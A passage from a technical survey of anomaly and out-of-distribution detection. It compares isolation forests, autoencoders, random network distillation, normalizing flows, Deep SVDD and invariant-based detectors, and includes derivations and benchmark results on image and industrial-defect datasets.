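The isolation forest misses both the gap point and the point off the line. The gap point lies deeper in the trees than the training points at ±6, and it would still be deeper if it were in the training data (3.2 cuts compared with 2.9). Zheng and colleagues proved that an isolation forest detects a lone central anomaly only if the gaps on both sides grow with the square root of the number of normal points. For the neighbour score, the gap needed depends instead on $k$ and on how unevenly the normal points are spaced. They consider it an advantage that the forest has no $k$ to tune, since a neighbour score with a small $k$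 can miss a group of anomalies close together. Their theorems cover only data with one feature.

Adding the second coordinate would not help the forest detect the point off the line. Every cut on that coordinate falls between −0.1 and 0.1, so (4.5, 1) follows the same path as (4.5, 0.1). For the same reason, (900, 0) has the same depth as (9, 0).

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder's anomaly score for an input $x$ is the error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$, where $\hat x$ is the reconstruction from the compressed code. A short code is meant to have room only for the ways normal inputs vary, so the reconstruction should lose whatever else an anomalous input contains.

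If both networks are linear, the best autoencoder with $q$ numbers in its code projects the input onto the $q$ largest principal components, and the error is the squared length of the residual. On the eight points above, a one-number code would keep the first coordinate. The error is then 1 for the point off the line and 0.01 for the training points, but 0 for both the gap point and the point beyond the end.

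A nonlinear autoencoder can follow a curve, but its decoder is continuous, so a one-number code still produces an unbroken curve. If that curve reaches both clusters, it has to cross the gap between them, and inputs on the part of the curve in the gap have no error. With a two-number code, the network can copy every input with zero error.

Something similar can happen with images even when the code is short. A decoder that has learned to build pictures from edges, strokes and patches of colour can build unfamiliar pictures from the same parts. This may be why the plain reconstruction network in Bauer's comparison did little better than chance on one set of industrial photographs. Normal images with fine texture can also be wrongly flagged as anomalous, because they may contain more detail than the code can hold.

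### Predicting a random network

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, give four reasons why prediction error can be high. The model may have seen too few similar inputs, the outcome may be random, the model may be unable to represent the answer, or training may have failed to find it. Only the first reason indicates novelty. They designed a prediction task that avoids randomness and unrepresentable answers.

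Their method, random network distillation (RND), uses two networks. The target $g$ has random weights that never change. The predictor $u$ trains to match the target's outputs on the training data, and the anomaly score is

$$\epsilon^2(x) = \frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(u_i(x)-g_i(x)\big)^2$$

over their $K$ outputs. The target always gives the same answer to the same input, and the predictor can represent that answer if it has the same architecture.

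Burda and colleagues developed RND to reward game-playing agents for reaching unfamiliar situations. To test it as a novelty score, they trained a predictor on handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. The predictor's error on new images of that digit fell as the digit's share of the training data rose. They noted that a perfect predictor would match the target network on every input and so detect nothing, but concluded from this test that a predictor trained by ordinary methods does not generalise that far.

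A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights, and the variance of their predictions is a common measure of uncertainty. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, proved that for infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared RND error equals this variance.

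The proof relies on a known property of very wide networks, which is that training changes their outputs in a linear way. Let $X$ be the training inputs and $u_0$ the predictor before training. After training, the predictor is

$$u_\infty(x) = u_0(x) + A_x\big(g(X)-u_0(X)\big),$$

where $A_x$ is a row of fixed weights that spread corrections from the training inputs to $x$. Subtracting $g(x)$ and writing $\epsilon_0 = u_0-g$ for the error before training gives

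$$\epsilon_\infty(x) = \epsilon_0(x) - A_x\,\epsilon_0(X).$$

An ensemble member that starts as $f_0$ deviates from the ensemble's average by $f_0(x)-A_x f_0(X)$, which has the same form. Since $\epsilon_0$ is the difference of two independent random networks, its variance is twice that of $f_0$, hence the factor of one half. With $K$ outputs, half the score has the same distribution as the sample variance of $K+1$ separately trained networks, so one pair of networks can replace an ensemble.

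The proof assumes that the predictor, target and ensemble members have the same architecture and independent random starts. It also assumes that training uses the whole dataset at every step, in infinitely small steps, until the training error is zero. The networks are infinitely wide and, unlike practical networks, don't learn new features. In a test with ten training points and two-layer networks, the two quantities became closer as the networks became wider. The proof doesn't establish whether an ensemble's variance is a good OOD score.

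### Replacing the random target with a constant

If $g$ is a constant $c$, the predictor learns to give one fixed output on the training data, like a soft invariant or a Deep SVDD network with its fixed centre. Putting $g=c$ into the equation for the trained predictor gives an expected squared error of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u_\infty(x)-c)^2\big] = V(x) + c^2\,(1-A_x\mathbf 1)^2,$$

where $V(x)$ is the ensemble variance and $A_x\mathbf 1$ is the sum of the weights in $A_x$. With a random target, the expected error is $2V(x)$. A target of zero therefore halves every expected score and leaves the ranking unchanged. This agrees with Burda and colleagues' remark that even predicting zero can work as a novelty signal. A nonzero constant adds a term that varies between inputs and can change the ranking.

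A network that outputs zero everywhere would also fit the zero target perfectly. In this idealised setting, training doesn't reach that solution because it changes the predictor only as much as the training data requires and leaves the rest of its random initialisation in place. The signal comes entirely from that remaining randomness, so it disappears if something else removes the randomness.

A predictor with a single linear layer, no bias and standard normal starting weights shows the difference. Suppose all the training points lie exactly on the horizontal axis. Training corrects the weight on the first coordinate and never changes the weight on the second. At (4.5, 1), where the residual has length 1, the expected squared errors are:

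| Predictor | Random linear target | Target of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | 2 | 1 |
| Start at zero, or weight decay removes the random start | 1 | 0 |

In general, the random start and the random target each contribute the squared length of the residual. The random target protects against collapse because training cannot alter it. Deep SVDD has a constant target and uses weight decay, so it needs other safeguards.

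### Predictors that generalise too well

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, found a case that contradicts the conclusion drawn from the handwritten digits. When they trained RND on points around a circle, the errors were as low in the empty middle as near the training points. The predictor had learned the target well enough on the circle to match it in the middle too.

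Their analysis treats the predictor as a very wide network that starts at zero. With many outputs, the score approaches

$$k(x,x) - 2A_x\,k(X,x) + A_x\,k(X,X)\,A_x^{\top},$$

where $k(x,x')$ is the covariance between the target's outputs at two inputs. The score is low wherever the predictor's weights $A_x$ suit the way the target varies. In standard RND the two networks usually have the same architecture, so the target mostly varies in ways that the predictor learns easily.

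Jeong and colleagues replace the target network with random waves, $g_j(x)=\sqrt2\cos(\omega_j^{\top}x+b_j)$. Each frequency vector $\omega_j$ comes from a Gaussian whose spread is $1/\alpha$, and the shift $b_j$ is random. The covariance between the target's values at $x$ and $x'$ is then $e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/(2\alpha^2)}$, so the developer can set $\alpha$ to control how quickly the target becomes unpredictable away from the data. In the earlier example with $\alpha=1$, the correlation between the target's value at a test point and its value at the nearest training points is 0.01 for the point in the gap and 0.88 for the point inside a cluster. A much larger $\alpha$ would make the target predictable in the gap again, and a much smaller one would make the scores noisy.

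In two-dimensional examples, the new target separated the data from its surroundings more clearly. The other tests measured how well agents performed when the score guided what they explored or avoided. On 18 datasets of recorded robot movements, agents averaged 87.8 points with the new target, 82.5 with standard RND and 85.9 with a variant that uses several random targets. On six maze datasets, the averages were 76.6, 61.0 and 76.0. Jeong and colleagues chose $\alpha$ for each dataset by trying several values, and they did not report how well the score detects OOD inputs.

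Noise could be a serious problem for such a detector. Jeong and colleagues consider two observations of the same scene that differ only by independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in $q$ coordinates. The average correlation between the target's outputs for the two observations is $(1+2\sigma^2/\alpha^2)^{-q/2}$. If $\sigma$ is a tenth of $\alpha$, this is 0.37 for 100 noisy coordinates but only 0.00005 for 1,000, so a familiar scene could look new every time. They suggest using a larger $\alpha$ for the noisy directions, but this requires knowing which ones they are.

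## Is distance from a fixed value the same as low probability?

Soft invariants and Deep SVDD score an input by its distance from a fixed value, while density models score it by how improbable it is. For a single Gaussian, the two give the same ranking, because

$$-\log p(x) = \tfrac12\, d(x)^2 + \tfrac12\log\det(2\pi\Sigma),$$

where $d$ is the Mahalanobis distance and the last term is the same for every input. The two people in the example of height and arm span, with Mahalanobis distances of about 10 and 1, therefore differ in density by a factor of about $10^{21}$.

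The Mahalanobis distance is the Euclidean length of the vector $z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$. The linear map from $x$ to $z$ scales volume by the same factor everywhere, so the volume term doesn't change whether ranking inputs by distance matches ranking them by low probability. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (Abu Zaid, Katzke, Müller and Neider, October 2025) extends this agreement to nonlinear maps with the same property.

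### Maximum likelihood as a one-class loss

A uniformly scaling flow is a normalizing flow whose Jacobian determinant has the same value at every input. The additive coupling layers described earlier have determinant 1. Abu Zaid and colleagues combine them with learned linear layers, so the determinant of the whole flow can be any nonzero constant. Let $\kappa(W)$ be the absolute value of this determinant, which depends on the network's weights $W$ but not on the input.

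Suppose the latent distribution is a Gaussian with mean $c$ and variance ½ in each of $D$ directions. Its density at $z$ is $\pi^{-D/2}e^{-\lVert z-c\rVert^2}$, so the change-of-variables formula gives

$$-\log p(x) = \lVert\phi(x;W)-c\rVert^2 - \log\kappa(W) + \tfrac{D}{2}\log\pi.$$

The last term doesn't affect training. Maximising the likelihood of $n$ training inputs therefore means solving

$$\min_W\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert\phi(x_i;W)-c\rVert^2 \;-\; \log\kappa(W).$$

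The first term is the simple Deep SVDD loss. The second replaces weight decay and prevents collapse. Suppose the average squared distance from $c$ is $A$, and training multiplies every distance by $s$. The loss becomes $s^2A - D\log s$ plus a constant, which grows without limit as $s$ approaches zero. It is lowest when the average squared distance is $D/2$, which is 5 in ten dimensions. Shrinking every distance to a tenth would then lower the first term from 5 to 0.05 but raise the second by 23.

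The determinant can also grow too large. If all the training data lies exactly on a line in the plane, a flow can stretch the perpendicular direction indefinitely. The distances for the training data stay the same while $-\log\kappa$ keeps falling. This corresponds to dividing by a variance of zero in the Mahalanobis distance. Abu Zaid and colleagues limit this growth by penalizing determinants far from 1.

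Because $\kappa$ is the same for every input, the distance from $c$ ranks inputs exactly as the model's density does. The model's density may still differ from the true one. Draxler, Wahl and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows* that flows with a constant determinant cannot represent every distribution. For example, suppose three cells of equal size hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the data, while three latent cells of that size hold 60%, 25% and 15% of the Gaussian. A map that can't change volumes does best by matching the cells from most to least probable, so the model ranks the data cells correctly but assigns them probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%.

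That argument lets the map cut space into pieces, but a real flow is continuous. Draxler and colleagues also proved that the density of such a flow has as many peaks as its latent distribution, so a flow with a Gaussian latent distribution has only one. If the data forms two clusters, the flow leaves a thin bridge of high density between them, and an anomaly on the bridge gets a low anomaly score. A latent distribution with several peaks would help, but then distance from a single point $c$ would no longer rank inputs by density.

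### Inverting the ranking

Deep SVDD's network has no such constraint, and its loss can be close to zero while its ranking is exactly backwards. Abu Zaid and colleagues prove this for data from a standard Gaussian in $d>2$ dimensions. Taking $c$ as the origin for simplicity, their example in vector form is

$$F(x) = \frac{x}{\alpha\lVert x\rVert^2}.$$

The output has length $1/(\alpha\lVert x\rVert)$, so inputs further from the mean, which are rarer, land closer to $c$. The average of $1/\lVert x\rVert^2$ over the Gaussian is $1/(d-2)$, which gives a loss, leaving out weight decay, of

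$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert F(x)\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{\alpha^2(d-2)}.$$

With $d=10$ and $\alpha=10$, the loss is only 0.00125. Three inputs show the inversion:

| Distance of input from the mean | Density relative to the peak | Distance of output from $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 0.025 |

Dividing every input by 89.4 would also give a loss of 0.00125 but would rank the inputs correctly, so the loss does not favor the correct map over the inverted one. A uniformly scaling flow cannot represent the inverted map, because that map shrinks small volumes about a million times more at distance 4 than at distance 2.

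The proof shows only that inversion is possible. A real network could at most approximate $F$, which is discontinuous at the mean, and the proof doesn't show that training would find such an approximation. To see what happens in practice, Abu Zaid and colleagues trained Deep SVDD and two kinds of flow on a mixture of two Gaussians. One had a variance of 1 in every direction, and the other had a variance of 5 in half the directions and ½ in the rest. This difference tends to make a flow stretch some regions more than others. They tried ten configurations for each method at 2, 8, 32 and 128 dimensions, and compared the latent distances of the best model with the true density.

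Only the uniformly scaling flow kept a consistent relation between latent distance and density up to 128 dimensions. The flow with a varying determinant kept it in lower dimensions but lost it at 128. Deep SVDD's distances looked almost random in low dimensions, and its outputs formed separate clusters in high dimensions. The two flows estimated density about equally well in all dimensions, so a flow with a varying determinant can estimate density well even when its latent distance is a poor guide to it.

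### When distance and density disagree, which detects more?

When the determinant varies, the developer must choose between the latent distance and the full density. Mendiratta, Weitz and Duarte (2026), in *Localized anomaly detection with a calorimeter normalizing flow*, compared them on simulated data from a calorimeter, a device that measures the energy of particles by absorbing them. They trained a flow on single photons. The anomalies were hypothetical particles that decay at the front of the device into two photons so close together that their signals overlap.

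At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary photons, the squared latent distance caught 42% of these particles and the density of the energy pattern caught 0.6%. The volume term alone caught 0.2%, so including it in the density masked the useful signal from the distance. The 42% is an average over five trained flows, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

Most of this gap disappeared when Mendiratta and colleagues summed the terms separately over 14 regions centred on the point of impact and used the largest standardised sum. The two photons alter only a few of the 504 cells, and random variation in the others hides the change. With the regional sums, the distance detected 96.4% of the particles and the density terms 96.9%. Locating the anomaly therefore mattered more than choosing between distance and density.

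Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on classifier features and scored inputs both by the full density and by the Gaussian density of the latent vector alone, which depends only on the vector's distance from zero. The distance score did better on both OOD groups for CIFAR-10 (by 2 points on the near group) and for 200 ImageNet classes (by 7 points on the near group), but slightly worse on both groups for CIFAR-100. They suggest that diffusion models learn the noisier levels first, so the latent vector may become informative before the full density does.

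In experiments by Kim and colleagues on 47 tables, the best simple flow was NICE, an early flow whose log-determinant term is the same for every input. With the usual Gaussian latent distribution, ranking inputs by NICE's density is therefore the same as ranking them by distance from the center of the latent space, yet its average was about 9 points above Deep SVDD's 76.9%. This result fits the theory, although the two networks differ in more than the log-determinant term.

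### Replacing the flows in industrial detectors

Abu Zaid and colleagues also replaced the flows in three detectors of industrial defects, CFlow, FastFlow and U-Flow. Each fits a flow with a varying determinant to features from a pretrained backbone. The replacement uses additive coupling layers and extra linear layers to make the determinant constant. The table gives the AUROC for whole images, with the standard deviation over three runs:

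| Detector | MVTec, original | MVTec, uniform scaling | VisA, original | VisA, uniform scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFlow | 72.5 ± 12.8% | 90.8 ± 1.1% | 82.5 ± 8.3% | 88.4 ± 0.9% |
| FastFlow | 91.3 ± 1.5% | 91.0 ± 0.9% | 88.0 ± 1.7% | 87.7 ± 0.6% |
| U-Flow | 92.7 ± 4.6% | 94.5 ± 0.6% | 84.6 ± 6.7% | 85.6 ± 0.6% |

The new versions varied less between runs in every case, but only CFlow improved by a large margin. Abu Zaid and colleagues used the original papers' settings for both versions without tuning them, so the scores are below the best published ones. The original CFlow averaged 32.6% on metal nuts, with a standard deviation of 42.6 points, which suggests that some training runs failed. The new version reached 99.3%. Careful tuning might have prevented the failures and removed much of the gain.

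The averages also don't show some large losses in individual categories. CFlow fell from 97.7% to 72.1% on metal grids, and FastFlow fell from 91.8% to 71.0% on cables. FastFlow needed the extra linear layers, because with additive coupling alone its MVTec average dropped by about 7 points.

A varying determinant can become extremely large in some regions and destabilise training, which Abu Zaid and colleagues often saw when they combined one with their linear layers. The experiment therefore supports using constant determinants to make training more reliable, but it doesn't isolate the effect of making distance agree with density. U-Flow is the most relevant case, because its image score is already the largest value in a map of squared latent coordinates. Its average rose by 1.8 points on MVTec and 1.0 on VisA, and each gain was smaller than the original version's standard deviation on that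 dataset.

### Density rankings depend on the coordinates

Even a perfect density ranking depends on how the developer describes the inputs. A table of cars can list fuel use in kilometres per litre or in litres per 100 kilometres. The two columns hold the same information, but a car in a dense part of one may be in a sparse part of the other. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that with unlimited data, whether an input is anomalous should not depend on such a choice, as it does when density is the criterion.

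Suppose $x$ is positive and has density $e^{-x}$. Now describe the same inputs by $u = 1-e^{-x}$ or by $v=\sqrt{1-e^{-x}}$. Both increase with $x$, so neither loses any information. The density of $v$ is the density of $x$ divided by the slope $dv/dx$, which works out to $2v$:

| Coordinate | First input | Its density | Second input | Its density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.5 | 0.61 | 2 | 0.14 |
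| $u$ | 0.39 | 1 | 0.86 | 1 |
| $v$ | 0.63 | 1.25 | 0.93 | 1.86 |

The second input is more anomalous in the top row, and the first is more anomalous in the bottom row. In the middle row, all inputs have the same density, so a density detector can't rank them. The typicality test fails there too, since every input's log density equals the average.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that for nearly any ranking of inputs, some invertible change of a single coordinate produces a density with that ranking. They also prove that in two or more dimensions, one can swap the densities of two chosen inputs without changing the overall distribution. So the fact that a flow's latent vectors follow a standard Gaussian doesn't determine which inputs land near the Gaussian's centre.

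A constant determinant removes this last ambiguity, because a map that preserves the distribution and all volumes must preserve the density at every point. But the ranking still depends on the coordinates in which the flow receives its inputs. If a developer replaced $x$ with $v$ before training, a perfectly fitted uniformly scaling flow would reverse the ranking of the two inputs in the table.

The effect can be large for real images. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) calculated how the log density of 20 CIFAR-10 images changes when pixels are described by hue, saturation and brightness instead of red, green and blue. The shift ranged from 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension across the images. The average gap in log density between CIFAR-10 and house numbers in Nalisnick and colleagues' experiment was 1.07 bits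 per dimension, so the choice of colour coordinates could change which images a detector flags.

The ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$ does not have this problem, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) also points out. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels. A developer who ranks inputs by low density alone implicitly assumes that OOD inputs are uniform in the chosen coordinates. If they are uniform in $v$, the ratio is 0.80 for the first input in the table and 0.54 for the second, so the first is more likely to be OOD. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that developers should make such assumptions explicit, for instance by choosing a distribution for the anomalies.

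Dauncey and colleagues remove the dependence on coordinates in another way. They score an image by the gradient of its log density with respect to the model's parameters, which is large if training on that image would change the model a lot. A change of coordinates adds a term to the log density that does not involve the parameters, so the term disappears from the gradient. Their detector did better than the typicality test for most combinations of model and image dataset.

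One objection to Le Lan and Dinh is that OOD inputs may lie outside the region that training data can occupy, where the true density is zero in any coordinates. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath assumed this when they attributed density models' failures to estimation error. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise in the data makes the density positive everywhere.

### Do invariants avoid the problem?

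Exact invariants still hold after a change of coordinates. If a function is zero on the training data and non-zero at some other input, both facts remain true when the function and the inputs are rewritten in new coordinates. A smooth invertible change of coordinates multiplies each gradient by an invertible matrix, so non-zero gradients stay non-zero and linearly independent gradients stay linearly independent. The 2024 definition by Doorenbos and colleagues requires only these properties of the gradients. Their earlier definition required gradients of unit length at right angles to one another, and those lengths and angles can change with the coordinates.

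Soft invariants are therefore more vulnerable to a change of units. Suppose two uncorrelated features have mean zero and variances of 4 and 0.01. The tightest affine invariant is the second feature, and an input at (0, 1) has a score of 1/0.01 = 100. If the second feature is measured in units 100 times smaller, its variance becomes 100. The first feature is then the tightest invariant, and a detector that uses only that invariant gives the same input a score of 0.

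The full Mahalanobis distance avoids this, because its square is 100 in both units. Invertible linear changes of coordinates don't affect it, as long as the developer doesn't apply shrinkage. Non-linear changes can still reverse the order of two inputs' distances. For the density $e^{-x}$, the mean and standard deviation are both 1, so the inputs 0.05 and 2 have Mahalanobis distances of 0.95 and 1.00. In the coordinate $v$, their distances are 1.89 and 1.12. The non-linear invariants have a similar weakness, because a network that preserves volume in one set of coordinates generally does not in another.

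The choice of coordinates matters less when an input breaks the regularity badly. If a violation is 1,000 times the typical training error, a change of coordinates can hide it only by stretching some regions about 1,000 times more than others. Density is similarly robust for inputs far outside the region that the data occupies. The two approaches differ on inputs that are merely rare, such as the Lundehund. Density can rank a Lundehund as more or less anomalous than a German Shepherd depending on the coordinates. A detector that keeps only the tight invariants gives both dogs a low anomaly score, unless the change of coordinates is extreme enough to alter which invariants are tight.

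## Results on images: the scoring rule and the features

For images, the coordinates are usually the features of a pretrained backbone, so a detector's accuracy depends on both the backbone and the rule that turns its features into a score. Published comparisons often change both at once, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a difference in accuracy.

### Seventy-three experiments

In 2022, Doorenbos and colleagues compared ten label-free detectors in 73 experiments, which they grouped into five tasks:

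- CIFAR classes (30 experiments): one-against-the-rest tests on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and the twenty broad categories of CIFAR-100.
- Industrial defects (15): the MVTec categories.
- Medical images (7): corrupted retinal scans, corrupted chest X-rays, chest X-rays that show disease, and photographs of the retina at four stages of diabetic eye disease.
- CIFAR-10 against SVHN (1).
- Changes of style (20): DomainNet, a collection that shows the same kinds of object in photographs, infographics, sketches, quick drawings, clip art and paintings. Photographs are in-distribution in ten experiments and infographics in the other ten.

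They ran each method with its published default settings, because tuning would have required OOD examples. In 2024 they added their own NL-Invs and an isolation forest, DIF. The table gives AUROCs for seven of the detectors:

| Detector | CIFAR classes | Defects | Medical | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | Styles | Mean of 5 tasks | Mean of 73 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 53.8% | 82.0% | 55.8% | 8.8% | 34.5% | 47.0% | 53.9% |
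| CFlow | 75.0% | 95.7% | 68.8% | 6.6% | 61.8% | 61.6% | 74.1% |
| DN2 | 91.2% | 86.2% | 76.7% | 57.4% | 76.0% | 77.5% | 84.1% |
| DIF | 85.8% | 81.8% | 72.1% | 80.3% | 80.4% | 80.1% | 82.1% |
| MSCL | 96.3% | 86.4% | 75.2% | 88.3% | 74.4% | 84.1% | 86.1% |
| MahaAD | 92.4% | 91.3% | 75.7% | 94.3% | 78.6% | 86.5% | 86.8% |
| NL-Invs | 93.3% | 85.8% | 77.2% | 97.8% | 85.5% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

Glow models the density of raw pixels. The other six methods use the same backbone, ResNet-101, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. CFlow fits a normalizing flow to local features from several levels of the network. DN2 uses only the features of the next-to-last layer and averages the distances to the two nearest training images. MSCL also uses nearest neighbours, but first retrains the last two blocks of the backbone on the in-distribution images.

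The best detector changes with the task. CFlow leads on industrial defects by more than four points, but on CIFAR-10 against SVHN it does even worse than Glow. Even with pretrained features, a density model can evidently score house numbers as more normal than its training data. Glow's results on DomainNet fit the complexity explanation of that failure. When photographs were in-distribution, its AUROC was about 3% for quick drawings, which are a few lines on a plain background.

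On medical images, DN2, MSCL and MahaAD are within two points of each other overall, partly because several of the tests are very easy or nearly impossible. MahaAD reached 99.8% on corrupted chest X-rays but 52.1% on the mildest stage of eye disease, where no detector did much better than chance. On the most severe stage, MahaAD reached 79.9% and DN2 85.4%.

The overall ranking also depends on the averaging method. Averaging over the five tasks gives the single experiment with house numbers as much weight as all thirty CIFAR experiments together. MahaAD leads DN2 by 9.0 points in that average, and 7.4 of those points come from the house-number experiment. If every experiment counts equally, the lead shrinks to 2.7 points.

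### Several layers or a better rule?

MahaAD and DN2 differ in their scoring rule, but also in the features they use. MahaAD adds up distances from several levels of the backbone, while DN2 uses one layer. The 2024 paper by Doorenbos and colleagues includes an ablation, a test that changes one part of a method at a time, which helps separate the two effects:

| Scoring rule | Levels of the backbone | Mean of 5 tasks |
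|---|---|---|
| Two nearest neighbours (DN2) | one | 77.5% |
| Two nearest neighbours | three | 86.2% |
| Linear invariants (MahaAD) | three | 86.5% |
| Non-linear invariants, forward loss only | three | 86.9% |
| Non-linear invariants, both losses | three | 87.2% |
| Non-linear invariants plus neighbours | three | 87.9% |

With features from three levels, nearest neighbours come within 0.3 points of MahaAD. Almost all of the nine-point gap between DN2 and MahaAD therefore comes from how the detectors use the backbone rather than the Mahalanobis distance. The three-level neighbour score also differs from DN2 because it divides the distance at each level by the average distance among the training images and gives more weight to levels with more invariants. These are also choices about how to prepare and combine features, so they don't change the conclusion.

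The ablation gives only overall averages, so the two rules could still differ on individual tasks. Adding the neighbour score to the non-linear invariants raised the average by 0.7 points, as much as replacing linear invariants with non-linear ones did, which suggests that the two rules make different mistakes. The first table reports this combined score for NL-Invs, so its leading benchmark result depends partly on nearest-neighbour detection.

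Another experiment appears to favour invariants more strongly. Doorenbos and colleagues kept the number of training images constant but drew them from more and more CIFAR-10 classes. All the detectors became worse at flagging images from unseen classes, as the theory of invariants predicts, because the class is no longer constant across the training data. House numbers and handwritten digits still break other regularities, and MahaAD continued to detect them, while DN2 and MSCL got worse. But DN2 again used a single layer, so this result may also be partly due to MahaAD's extra layers.

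### Changing the backbone

When the detectors all use features from the same three levels of ResNet-101, changing the scoring rule changes the average by 1.7 points. Changing the backbone has a larger effect. MahaAD averaged 82.4% with the small ResNet-18, 86.5% with ResNet-101 and 89.3% with EfficientNet-b4, a range of about seven points. Some of EfficientNet's gain over ResNet-101 may come from resolution, because it received images 380 pixels wide and the ResNets received images 224 pixels wide.

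A backbone's accuracy at recognising objects matters more than its size. On the CIFAR classes, NL-Invs reached 87.8% with ResNet-18 and 93.3% with EfficientNet-b0, which has half as many parameters but is more accurate on ImageNet (76.3% compared with 69.8%). ResNet-101 and a vision transformer sixteen times the size of EfficientNet-b0 also reached 93.3%. ConvNeXt-B, the most accurate of the five on ImageNet, reached 94.4%.

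The backbone can also change the ranking. In a second comparison, Doorenbos and colleagues used ResNet-18 for every method and tuned the methods' settings on one of the 73 experiments, photographs against quick drawings. MSCL then averaged 85.1% and overtook MahaAD, which has no settings to tune and scored 82.4%. NL-Invs still ranked first, with 86.8%. Its lead over MahaAD grew from 1.4 to 4.4 points, and more than half of that lead came from the experiment with house numbers. The scoring rule may therefore matter more when the features are weaker, although tuning could account for part of the change. Tuning on OOD images from the benchmark can help a method considerably. One density-based detector, DDV, rose from 63.9% to 85.8% on the style experiments, which include the one used for tuning.

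The detector SSD gives a rough idea of what happens without pretraining. It trains a network from scratch on unlabeled in-distribution images, then computes the Mahalanobis distance in the last layer. It reached 83.6% on the CIFAR classes and 65.8% on industrial defects, compared with MahaAD's 92.4% and 91.3%. SSD used images only 32 pixels wide, which is a serious handicap when the anomaly is a small scratch. But on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, SSD's published score of 99.6% is higher than MahaAD's 94.3%, so pretrained features are not always better.

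### One-class losses on pretrained features

Doorenbos and colleagues didn't run Deep SVDD in their benchmark, but their supplement lists its published scores next to those of other methods. One of these methods, PANDA (Reiss, Cohen and colleagues, 2021), uses a loss similar to Deep SVDD's but starts from a pretrained network.

| Detector | Starting point | One-class training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
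|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | no ImageNet pretraining | yes | 64.8% | 67.0% |
| DN2 | pretrained on ImageNet | no | 92.9% | 90.3% |
| PANDA | pretrained on ImageNet | yes | 96.2% | 94.1% |

On CIFAR-10, PANDA is 31 points ahead of Deep SVDD, and DN2, which does no one-class training, is 28 points ahead. The one-class loss therefore helps, but it contributes much less than the features. This comparison is approximate because most of the figures come from separate publications that used different networks.

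Bershtman and Cohen (2026) explain in *Adapting Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Anomaly Detection* that pulling all the training images towards one point often damages the features that made a pretrained network useful. PANDA limits this damage by stopping the training early and adding a penalty, called a regulariser. Bershtman and Cohen apply a similar loss to a pretrained model for tables, where it adds 0.3 to 0.7 points to a nearest-neighbour score.

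MSCL allows a better-controlled comparison, because it uses the same backbone as DN2 and also scores inputs by nearest neighbours. It retrains the backbone with a loss that pulls features towards a centre and a contrastive loss that compares pairs of images. MSCL scored 5 points higher than DN2 on the CIFAR classes and 31 points higher on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The two were practically level on industrial defects, and MSCL was 1.5 points worse on medical images and 1.6 points worse on changes of style. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the combined loss, because MSCL also scales its feature vectors to length 1.

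Retraining also has a practical drawback. Doorenbos and colleagues found no clear relation between MSCL's training loss and how well it detected OOD images, so a developer without OOD examples can't tell when to stop training.

### Subspaces and neighbours on recent backbones

The scores from the 73 experiments are now mostly of historical interest because newer backbones produce better features. Researchers still compare subspace and nearest-neighbour methods on industrial images, where detectors now work with very few normal examples.

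SubspaceAD, which Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev (2026), in *SubspaceAD*, introduced in February, uses the largest version of DINOv2. The backbone divides an image into small square patches and gives each one a vector of 1,536 numbers, which SubspaceAD averages over seven middle layers. The method then has three steps:

1. Collect the patch vectors from one to four normal images and from 30 rotated copies of each.
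2. Keep the principal components that together hold 99% of the variance.
3. Score each patch of a new image by its squared residual, and the whole image by the average of its highest 1% of patch scores.

Pröll and Hegenbart (2026) found in *One Subspace Is Not Enough* that about 940 components are needed to explain 99% of the variance, which leaves about 600 directions that act as soft linear invariants. Rippel and colleagues had found that, with an older backbone, the directions holding the last 1% of the variance were almost sufficient for detecting anomalies on MVTec.

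The main competitor, AnomalyDINO, compares each patch with its nearest neighbours among the stored patches. These are the AUROCs for whole images that Lendering and colleagues report:

| Normal images per category | MVTec, SubspaceAD | MVTec, AnomalyDINO | VisA, SubspaceAD | VisA, AnomalyDINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.1% | 96.6% | 93.2% | 87.4% |
| 4 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 94.7% | 92.6% |
| All | 99.2% | 99.5% | 98.2% | 97.6% |

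The subspace has its largest advantage when there is only one normal image. With few images, the stored patches are sparse, so an ordinary patch that looks slightly different is far from all of them. The subspace, however, also covers new combinations of the variations in those images. As the number of normal images grows, the stored patches cover more of the normal variation and the advantage shrinks.

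The backbone also accounts for part of the advantage. Pröll and Hegenbart reran both detectors in November 2026 on the same normal images, with AnomalyDINO on the smallest version of DINOv2, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters as the largest. On VisA, SubspaceAD led AnomalyDINO by 4.1 points with one normal image and by 2.6 with four. When they ran PatchCore on the features that SubspaceAD uses, it trailed SubspaceAD by only 1.6 and 0.4 points, and the 0.4-point gap is within the variation between runs. Roughly three-fifths of the one-image gap and most of the four-image gap therefore come from something other than the choice between a subspace and neighbours, most likely the larger backbone.

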